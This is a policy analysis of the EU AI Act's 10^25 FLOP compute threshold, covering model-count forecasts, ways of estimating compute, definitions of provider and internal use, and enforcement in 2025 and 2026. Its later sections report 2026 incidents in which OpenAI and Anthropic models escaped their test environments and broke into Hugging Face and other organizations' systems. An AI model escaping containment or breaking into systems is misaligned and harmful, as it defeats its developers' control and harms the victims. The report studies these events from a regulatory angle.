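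Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could finish more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs every month. Each run would use about twice the compute of the EU threshold. Lee expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, enough to train 2,000 of these models in nine months. The number of models above the threshold therefore depends mostly on how many organizations want to train a new model of that size when they could adapt an existing one. Past data provide little evidence of this demand, because until recently hardly any organization could afford to train a model that large.

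### The largest run has fallen behind the trend

Gemini Ultra's training compute was five times the EU's threshold. If the compute used in the largest training run had grown 4.5-fold a year for the next three years, it would have increased by a factor of about 91 (4.5³). The largest run of 2026 would then have taken about 4.6×10^27 FLOP, 456 times the threshold.

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the threshold but about a ninth of what the trend predicts. The trend held until Grok 4, since growth of 4.5-fold a year gives a tenfold increase in about a year and a half. No larger run is known to have followed.

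The leading companies now publish little, so a larger run may exist. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 FLOP and that the company's next big pretraining run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5×10^27. Nesov is an outsider inferring these figures from prices and chip numbers. Even the larger guess is only a third of the 2026 trend value.

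Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and according to backslashN, the company has since clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. Forecasters had expected larger models by now. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, more than half of the new models above 10^25 in 2026 would also be above 10^26. Anthropic is only one company, but it is among the two or three leading developers, so its disclosure is further evidence that the total above 10^26 is probably toward the bottom of the forecast ranges.

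A smaller largest run matters much less for the EU's threshold. The formula gives these numbers of new models a year, with s at 16 percent:

| Largest run of the year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6×10^27 (on trend) | 39 | 24 |
| 5×10^26 (largest known) | 25 | 10 |

If the largest run is one-ninth of its estimated size, the count of models above 10^25 falls by about a third and the count above 10^26 by more than half. The drop may be smaller if companies spread their growing stock of chips over more runs, because s would then fall and the number of models would rise.

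### A new flagship with less training compute

Epoch AI's researchers noticed one reason for the slowdown in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Their *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 also took less compute in total, including reinforcement learning and other post-training.

As a rough illustration, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. The techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, could let a model with only $20 million of pretraining reach the same overall performance with the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more post-training data, and it was under pressure from competitors. The compute estimate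 covers only the final training run, not experiments, and the company's total research compute probably still rose.

The researchers expected the pause to be short because, by one estimate, companies were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon make up most of the budget and could no longer grow so fast.

The episode showed that the largest models were not always the best. Training compute for the largest runs had grown about fivefold a year, yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4 most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Some of the very largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than rivals trained with less compute. This hardly matters for counting the models above a threshold, but it weakens any rule that judges a model's ability by how close its compute is to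 that of the largest run.

### Ordinary models and harmless models

Capturing 77 or 165 models is a problem only if the burden of regulating the extra models outweighs the benefit. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number could strain regulators and burden many developers needlessly. Erben and colleagues expect each assessment to take substantial expert time.

The number of models somewhat overstates the workload. The EU's duties apply to companies, and a developer with eight covered models can probably reuse most of its risk procedures for all of them. Kumar and Manning's totals also include every model since 2023, though companies retire old models and regulators have little reason to keep assessing them. The number of new models each year is a better guide to the workload, and Kumar and Manning's median for 2026 is 32, or fewer than three a month.

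It is also unclear how many of the extra models are harmless. Training has become more efficient, so a 10^25 run in late 2026 produces a much better model than it did in 2023. If efficiency improved at the historical rate of about threefold a year, the run is equivalent to one of 2.7×10^26 in December 2023, which is five times the size of Gemini Ultra's. A model near 10^25 today may be ordinary by current standards and still be more capable than anything lawmakers had in mind when they set the threshold.

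### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Regulators could avoid the growing count by defining the threshold relative to the largest run so far. The simplest version covers a model if its training compute C is more than a tenth of the largest run:

covered if and only if C > M/10

Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix M at the start of each three-month period and apply the rule to every model trained during it. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The median stays in that range because the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest does not depend on how large it is. A narrower band, down to about a third of the largest run, would cover 6 to 8. The yearly count is less certain than the medians, with 90 percent intervals running from 6 to 35 for the wider band.

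Erben and colleagues, who discuss the same idea, object that developers could not plan. A company might start a run of 4×10^25 FLOP when the largest known run is 10^26 and the threshold is therefore 10^25. If a rival then announces a run of 5×10^26, the threshold rises to 5×10^25, and the company has prepared for duties that no longer apply. This is annoying but not disastrous, and the rule would rarely surprise a company with new duties, because the largest run so far can only grow. The threshold would fall only if officials revised their estimate of the largest run downward. Epoch AI warns in *Data on AI Models* that even compute estimates it calls "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three.

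A more serious objection is that the leading companies could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Suppose a company has one model at 5×10^26 and several at 8×10^25, all of them covered. By announcing a run of 10^27, it would raise the threshold to 10^26 and free its smaller models from the rules. Or it could hide a very large run, which would keep the threshold low and leave smaller rivals subject to duties they would otherwise escape. Under a fixed threshold, one company's disclosures do not affect other companies' duties.

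Another problem is that the largest models are not always the best. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5×10^25, and only four models on Epoch's mid-2025 list are clearly above that: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch counted among the state-of-the-art models, would be exempt at an estimated 3.4×10^25. A single very large but disappointing run could raise the threshold enough to exempt most of the models people use.

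Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the growth trend across several frontier models, which would be harder for any single company to move. They also consider a review every six months, in which officials would set the threshold high enough to allow for another doubling of training compute and publish a likely range for later periods. They tentatively prefer a standing expert body that would watch developments and adjust the threshold when needed. This option would respond fastest, but it would bring back the uncertainty for developers and require a well-staffed authority.

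Kumar and Manning leave open whether a relative threshold is better than a fixed one, because the answer depends on where the risk comes from. If the risk comes from new abilities, only the models near the frontier need close attention. But if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone make a pathogen, it does not become safer when another company trains one with 10^28, unless the larger model or the time gained has helped society defend itself.

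## Whether the legal definitions can be applied consistently

Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold treat each model's training compute as a single known figure, but someone has to calculate that figure, and the law has to specify what to include. A fair test is whether an honest developer and an honest official, given the same records, would reach the same figure. Small disagreements can change whether a model near the threshold is covered, though they don't matter for a model at ten times the threshold. At least six of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025 were within 20 percent of 10^25 FLOP.

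The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain most of the detailed guidance on how to apply the AI Act's definitions. They came out two weeks before the obligations began to apply. The Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

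### Counting by chips and counting by parameters

The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U their utilization, the share of that speed they actually reached. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Assuming a peak speed of 3×10^14 and a utilization of 50 percent, its training compute was

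200,000 × 3,600 × 3×10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1×10^23 FLOP

The 50 percent figure is a guess. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models, and across that range the same chip-hours amount to between 4.3×10^22 and 1.3×10^23 operations.

Utilization also has more than one meaning. Erben and colleagues use it to mean the arithmetic a chip performs as a share of what it could perform. Common monitoring software reports the share of time the chip was busy, which can be close to 100 percent while the chip does less than half the arithmetic it is rated for. The Commission's formula specifies only the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", so two careful engineers could enter different numbers and get results that differ by a factor of two or more.

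The parameter method is the rule of thumb behind the DeepSeek-V3 estimate, with P for active parameters and D for training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, but about 5 percent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A detailed calculation that includes the omitted computation gives 4.06×10^25 FLOP, only about 7 percent more.

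The formula can give a badly wrong result if P is the wrong number. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters and restricts the formula to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is not dense. Applying the formula to all its parameters anyway would give 6×10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3×10^24, and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research found a factor of up to two. Even a twofold gap would not change the classification of Llama 3.1 405B, since half of 3.8×10^25 is still above 10^25. But if a model comes to 8×10^24 by parameters and 1.12×10^25 by hardware, its developer could honestly report either figure, and only the second triggers the presumption of systemic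 risk. Erben and colleagues would settle such cases by convention, requiring both calculations and using their geometric mean, here about 9.5×10^24.

It would also be a weaker check than it looks. Developers often calculate utilization from the model's own speed:

U = (6 × P × tokens per second) / (N × H)

If they put this into the hardware formula, N and H cancel, and the result is 6 × P × D again. The two methods then agree because they are the same calculation.

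The Commission lets providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A developer could therefore estimate that a model trained with 1.2×10^25 floating-point operations had used 9.5×10^24, which is within the margin, and not notify anyone. The Commission nevertheless wants the figure in a notification to two significant digits. A 30 percent margin is reasonable for a threshold that was chosen as a round number, but it means that between about 7×10^24 and 1.3×10^25, whether a model is counted as crossing the 10^25 threshold depends on how its compute is estimated.

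### Which computation counts

Even if the parties agree on the arithmetic, they can reach different totals if they disagree about what to count. The Act's preamble lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities that count toward the total. The Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

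The clearest dispute was over synthetic data, which is text or images that another model produced. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft, asked the Commission to leave it out of the count. It argued that a company rarely uses all the data it generates, and that isolating the compute behind the part it does use is "technically infeasible". According to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Microsoft's German subsidiary filed the paper and sent it to the economics ministry in June 2025. Microsoft had an interest in a lower count, and the paper also asked for a threshold of 10^26.

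The Commission kept synthetic data in the compute count but made the amount easier to calculate. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, so it needs only the total for the whole job, which its own records should show. But the guidelines give no rule for dividing the compute when several models train on one dataset. A company that buys text from a competitor's model also usually does not know how large that model is, which makes the compute hard to estimate.

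Erben and colleagues proposed counting computation by default and excluding it only under fixed criteria. Under their rule, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. All other computation is excluded. Techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total need no detailed tracking unless the regulator asks for it.

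AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, shows why the clause about the model's current state is necessary. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Language models that learn from their own attempts at problems raise the same issue on a smaller scale.

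The two approaches agree on most techniques but not on all.

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating reusable synthetic data, kept private | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Does not count |
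| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Ten existing models combined into one mixture of experts | All ten count | Only the largest counts |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | Does not count | Does not count |

These differences can be large. If each of the ten combined models took 10^25 FLOP, the total is 10^26 under the Commission's rule and 10^25 under the study's. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a company could hide compute by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones, but they found no evidence that any company has done so.

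In a hypothetical case involving synthetic data, a dense model with 405 billion parameters generates 15 trillion tokens, and a small model with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes 1.2×10^25 FLOP. Training the small model takes 7.2×10^23. Under the Commission's rule, the small model's total is 1.3×10^25, above the threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Under the study's rule, its total is far below the threshold. If the developer published the dataset, the small model's total under the Commission's rule would also fall to 7.2×10^23, although the model would be the same.

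The Commission exempts public data because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the internet are model-generated. Erben and colleagues leave out reusable data for a similar reason, but they acknowledge that the Act's preamble mentions synthetic data generation. The Commission's position fits the text of the law better. Companies that also operate in California need a separate compute total because that state's statute does not mention synthetic data.

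### General-purpose models and the most advanced ones

The Act's lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, apply to every general-purpose model, but its definition of that term contains no number. The Commission added a compute threshold. It considers a model probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft of April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it within three months because several of the models used to set the lower figure came from universities and nonprofits, and it considered those models unrepresentative.

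The preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations as the typical training compute for such a model, and supported the figure with eight unnamed examples ranging from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23. The compute threshold conflicts with the billion-parameter guideline in two of these examples. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, and one with 600 million exceeds it because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

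The figure is only indicative, so these cases matter less than they would under a strict definition. A model that transcribes speech is outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP because it does only one thing. An unusually versatile model can be inside the category even if it is below the threshold. The industry group BSA (2025) complained that relying on a compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may misidentify which companies the law covers. Microsoft accepted compute as the most practical measure for now, but wanted companies to be able to use capability tests instead.

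The guidelines clarify the Act's rules for the upper tier. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission expects their capabilities to rise over time and compares the provider's model with others at the time of notification. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its case.

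This lets ordinary new models leave the category and makes the fixed number less important. But the Commission does not specify how many models are "the most advanced" or how far behind them a model must be to leave. A developer and an official could reasonably disagree about whether a model ranked fifteenth in the world is still in the category.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Companies often adapt models that others have trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it changes the model significantly. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

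For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. A firm that trained the model further on 10 billion tokens of legal documents would use 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 10^10, or 2.4×10^22 FLOP, which is less than 0.1% of the original training compute. It would have to train on more than five trillion tokens to become the provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and says the test is mainly meant for the future.

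Whether a model is treated as a systemic risk can depend on who improves it. Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and later improves it with another 2.5×10^24. Under the guidelines this is one model with a total of 1.05×10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. If a different firm makes the same improvement, it does not become a provider, because it has used less than a third of the original compute (about 2.7×10^24 FLOP). The original developer's own version is still below the threshold. Neither company then has to treat the improved model as a systemic risk, even though it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, unless the Commission departs from its indicative one-third test.

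An earlier version of the rule would have closed this gap by adding the two amounts together. Microsoft objected that a small firm could then become subject to the Act's heaviest duties by making a trivial change to a model just below the compute threshold. Both rules produce odd results near the threshold, and the Commission chose the one that spares small firms.

The limit also depends on what the second firm knows. If it cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a fixed number, a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for all others. In the example, the limit for becoming a provider would drop about eightyfold, from 2.7×10^24 to 3.3×10^22. Two firms could make identical changes to the same model and have different duties because only one had seen the developer's figures. This is a realistic problem, since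 Microsoft pointed out that the draft code of practice required developers to disclose compute to regulators but not to the firms that build on their models.

The one-third test also assumes that a large change in ability takes a large amount of compute. DeepSeek-V3's further training into R1, a much stronger reasoner, is a counterexample. Erben and colleagues estimate that this training used roughly 20 percent of the total compute, or a quarter of the amount used to train V3, and DeepSeek's own cost figures imply even less. If another company had done this training, it would have used too little compute to meet the one-third threshold.

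### Where one model ends and the next begins

Developers now update models every few weeks, often under the same name, and sometimes sell several products built on one base model. The European Commission defines a model broadly, as starting with the large pretraining run and including everything the same provider does to it afterward, before or after release. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would therefore legally be one model, although lists of AI models usually count them as two.

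This sensibly prevents a developer from escaping the threshold by splitting a large total among successive versions. It also means a model can become subject to the heavier duties long after release. If a company launches a model at 9×10^24 FLOP and spends another 3×10^23 a month on improving it, the total passes 10^25 in the fourth month. Providers must therefore track their compute for as long as they develop the model. A company could object that the preamble refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", which seems to exclude later activities.

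Small models that a company distills from its own large one are harder to classify. The Commission mentions distillation as one reason for its broad definition, which suggests that the small model is part of the large one. But under the counting rules, the small model's total excludes the compute used to train the large model. An official could therefore treat a smaller, faster version of a leading model as part of a model with systemic risk, while its developer treated it as a separate model far below the threshold. The third draft of the code of practice would have made this disagreement less important by letting companies reuse their safety work on the original model if the derived model was no more capable.

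Erben and colleagues expect a more basic difficulty if companies move toward training that never stops, in which a model keeps learning and occasionally grows. No separate pretraining run would then mark the model's beginning. The Commission also counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds on, so a modest model built on many earlier versions could have all of their compute added to its total. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider training this way should notify the Commission when it commits to a training plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

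### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Selling access or publishing the weights clearly qualifies. If only the developer's employees use a model, it may not count as placed on the market, however much compute its training took.

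The Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the model is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a note by the law firm Weil, gives two examples. A model that a financial company's staff use to prepare investment recommendations for clients is covered, even though the clients never use it themselves. A model that another company's employees use to draft internal reports is not covered.

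An AI developer's strongest internal model falls between these cases. It may write much of the code for the company's products and help train the next model the company sells. Whether that makes it "essential" to a product is a matter of judgment. The question became urgent after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that a research model available only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role in the breach, and argues that companies cannot assume such models are exempt.

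Apollo Research, an organization that studies AI risks, makes the best developed case for covering models used internally in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The argument depends on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model combined with the software that makes it usable. The Act applies to providers who put a system "into service", which can include doing so for their own use. Under the preamble, a provider who builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. Since employees nearly always use a model through a system, most internal use would bring the model under the Act.

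The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. Apollo Research reads both exemptions narrowly. It borrows the meaning of scientific research from EU chemicals law, where the term covers small-scale laboratory work that is not aimed at a product. On that reading, a model that helps to build the next commercial model is not exempt. The argument is plausible, but it combines several provisions that legislators may not have written for this purpose, and Apollo Research calls the question open.

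According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers reply that the Act covers only models already on the market. The text supports the lawyers' reading, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a different argument from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument fits the Act better if the company later releases the model, because the duty to assess risks then covers the model's whole life, including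 development. It is weak if the company never intends to release the model.

A company that plans to sell a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must therefore notify the Commission, while one that plans to keep an equally large model to itself has no clear duty to tell anyone. California's statute leaves much less room for this dispute. It defines a frontier model by how the developer trained it, whether or not anyone sells it, and explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

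## The laws in operation, 2025 to 2026

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. California's statute took effect in January 2026. The record is short, but it includes a long debate over whether to change the EU's compute threshold and, in the summer of 2026, a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems.

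### The argument over raising 10^25

The Commission was considering a new threshold before the old one had applied to anyone. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision, combined with a mechanism that lets companies rebut the classification. A month earlier, Microsoft had asked for a threshold of 10^26. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate how they apply the Act.

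The experts already had part of what they wanted, because the Commission's guidelines, published the same month, explained how to contest the classification. This probably reduced the pressure to change the threshold.

Erben and colleagues gave the most detailed advice in a study for the Joint Research Centre. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. Officials would decide how to weigh these factors. Erben and colleagues also conceded that 10^25 may be reasonable if the EU wants to cover more than the leading models.

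Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such advice ages quickly, and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared. They also ask whether the authorities could pay for ablation studies, in which researchers train a model with and without one improvement to measure what it contributes. Without such experiments, officials depend on the companies for evidence of efficiency gains. The Commission never adopted the study's views as its own.

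The revision then slowed. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) described an internal Commission document that ranked the year's secondary legislation. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), the priorities included a review of the compute threshold, but the Commission put aside work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. It needs those criteria to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. By April, Bertuzzi reported, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. No draft delegated act appears to have followed by early December 2026.

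In the same period the EU amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus but left the threshold unchanged. Bertuzzi's 2025 report gives a likely reason: the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification package because it could change the number by itself. Legislation, supposedly the slower route, took eight months, while the Commission's delegated power has produced nothing in the 28 months since the Commission got it. Legislators probably moved faster because they had a deadline. Duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, and legislators had to act before then to postpone them, whereas leaving the threshold at 10^25 for another year has no particular consequence.

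In the break-even calculation for early legislation, the decisive quantity was p, the yearly chance that officials repair an outdated threshold. The EU's record says a little about it. The chance of going 28 months, or 2.33 years, without a repair is

(1 − p)^2.33

That probability is 0.20 at p = 0.5, 0.51 at p = 0.25, and 0.78 at p = 0.1. The record is therefore some evidence against an optimistic value such as 0.5, but it barely distinguishes 0.25 from 0.1, which lie on opposite sides of the break-even point of 0.18. The calculation also treats each year without a change as a failure, which is fair only if a change was overdue.

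If the European Commission had raised the AI Act's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP in the autumn of 2025, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen outside the presumption of systemic risk, judging by what Jared Kaplan disclosed about their training compute. In July 2026 Anthropic admitted that Claude models had broken into three organizations. The training compute of those particular models is not public, but under the higher threshold the Commission might first have had to prove that the Act's stricter duties applied to them.

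The delay also burdened developers of unremarkable models above 10^25, who had to comply or argue that they should be exempt. It is not known how many did either. Providers notify the AI Office through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to a European Commission web page. The notifications are not public.

### Powers and people

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information and documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to correct a fault or reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq.

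Officials would normally take these steps in order, starting with a request for information. A company that ignores the first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's news report *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, notes that refusing a request is punishable in itself. The Commission can therefore penalize a company for not responding without first proving that its model is dangerous.

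These powers cover every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. The threshold affects only which duties a provider has. For example, only providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents.

The AI Office has few people to enforce these rules. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, or about two for every current member of the safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with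 the most capable models. Erben and colleagues recommended a 10^26 threshold with the same aim, but officials can also pursue it by choosing which companies to question, without changing the threshold.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some accounts give the date as 29 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, publicly confirmed the requests. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers before the EU, describes the preceding year, when the duties applied but the office could not enforce them, as very cooperative.

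More than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data, either because they had not published the required summary of their training data or because they had not answered informal inquiries. A smaller set of requests, about safety, went to developers of some of the "most advanced" models, whom Virkkunen did not name. She told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how these companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, how they handle security recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

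Virkkunen explained that some providers did not get the safety questions because the office had been in close contact with them for months. The threshold may cover dozens of models, but officials sent their formal requests to the companies they knew least about or worried about most, which is how a rough first filter should work. This weakens the claim that an outdated threshold must overwhelm the regulator with ordinary models, although it doesn't help small companies that still have to do the paperwork.

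The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints by companies that build on someone else's model. Officials mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Erben and colleagues had recommended protected whistleblowing as one way to find undeclared training runs, and they also suggested investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

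### After the models escaped

In mid-July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, gaining access to some internal datasets and credentials. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude that the company had found in its own cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the OpenAI agent exploited an unknown flaw in internal software, while Claude had real internet access because a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, and got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

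OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed Commission officials on the incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The briefings came just before the enforcement powers began, but the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year.

How much credit the law deserves for this is debatable. The Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology companies, points out that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own. Both developers also soon published their own accounts. OpenAI filed a formal report with the AI Office as well, but Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act did require it but may not require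 reports of future incidents.

Their disagreement is about what counts as a serious incident and which models the Act covers, and has little to do with compute. The Act defines a serious incident as one that involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of some datasets and passwords does not fit easily into that definition. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which made the duty to report easier to establish. If an unreleased model had acted alone, the company's lawyers would have had a much better argument for not reporting the attack.

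A second OpenAI incident, RubyGems, came to light in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. So far, the vague word "serious" has been a bigger obstacle to learning about dangers in time than the precise compute threshold that critics worried about.

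The reports may also come too late to help. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, safety experts who investigated the Hugging Face attack found that OpenAI's staff had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and let training continue. If so, a report to a regulator would have been useful two months before the attack. Officials notified that the model would pass 10^25 would have known that it existed, but not that it was behaving this way.

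The Commission's response became more formal in the autumn. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October, and the panel then contributed questions to new requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every instance of a model breaching containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. KultureGeek reported that the replies arrived on 24 November.

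On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. In July, after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, he warned of "a very big price".

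By early December, the law had led to private briefings, a formal incident report and written answers to detailed questions, but not to a fine, an order to change a model, or a restriction on one. The questions are the best evidence so far that the legal basis matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen which incidents to describe in public, while the Commission asked for all of them and a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It is not yet public whether officials learned anything important from the answers.

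### No known designation below the line

The most important safeguard against an outdated threshold is the Commission's power to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. There is no public record of the Commission using this power. It also does not seem to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires it to publish and keep up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

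That list would show whether any model above 10^25 has left the category and how many models companies have notified, which can be compared with the forecasts. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission found no dangerous small model or did not look for one.

The Commission does not seem to have been looking very hard, at least at first. It appointed the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, only in June 2026, ten months after the duties began, and the panel first met in person in late November. In February the Commission had already put aside work on the criteria it would need to act on its own initiative. For most of the first year, the presumption at 10^25 was in practice the only part of the classification system that worked automatically.

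This neglect has not yet had bad consequences in any public case. The models in the known incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers, which the Commission was already watching. At the panel's November meeting, officials discussed the scope of its work on cyberattacks, manipulation, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, so the panel's alerts may start to matter in 2027.

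### Early practice in California and New York

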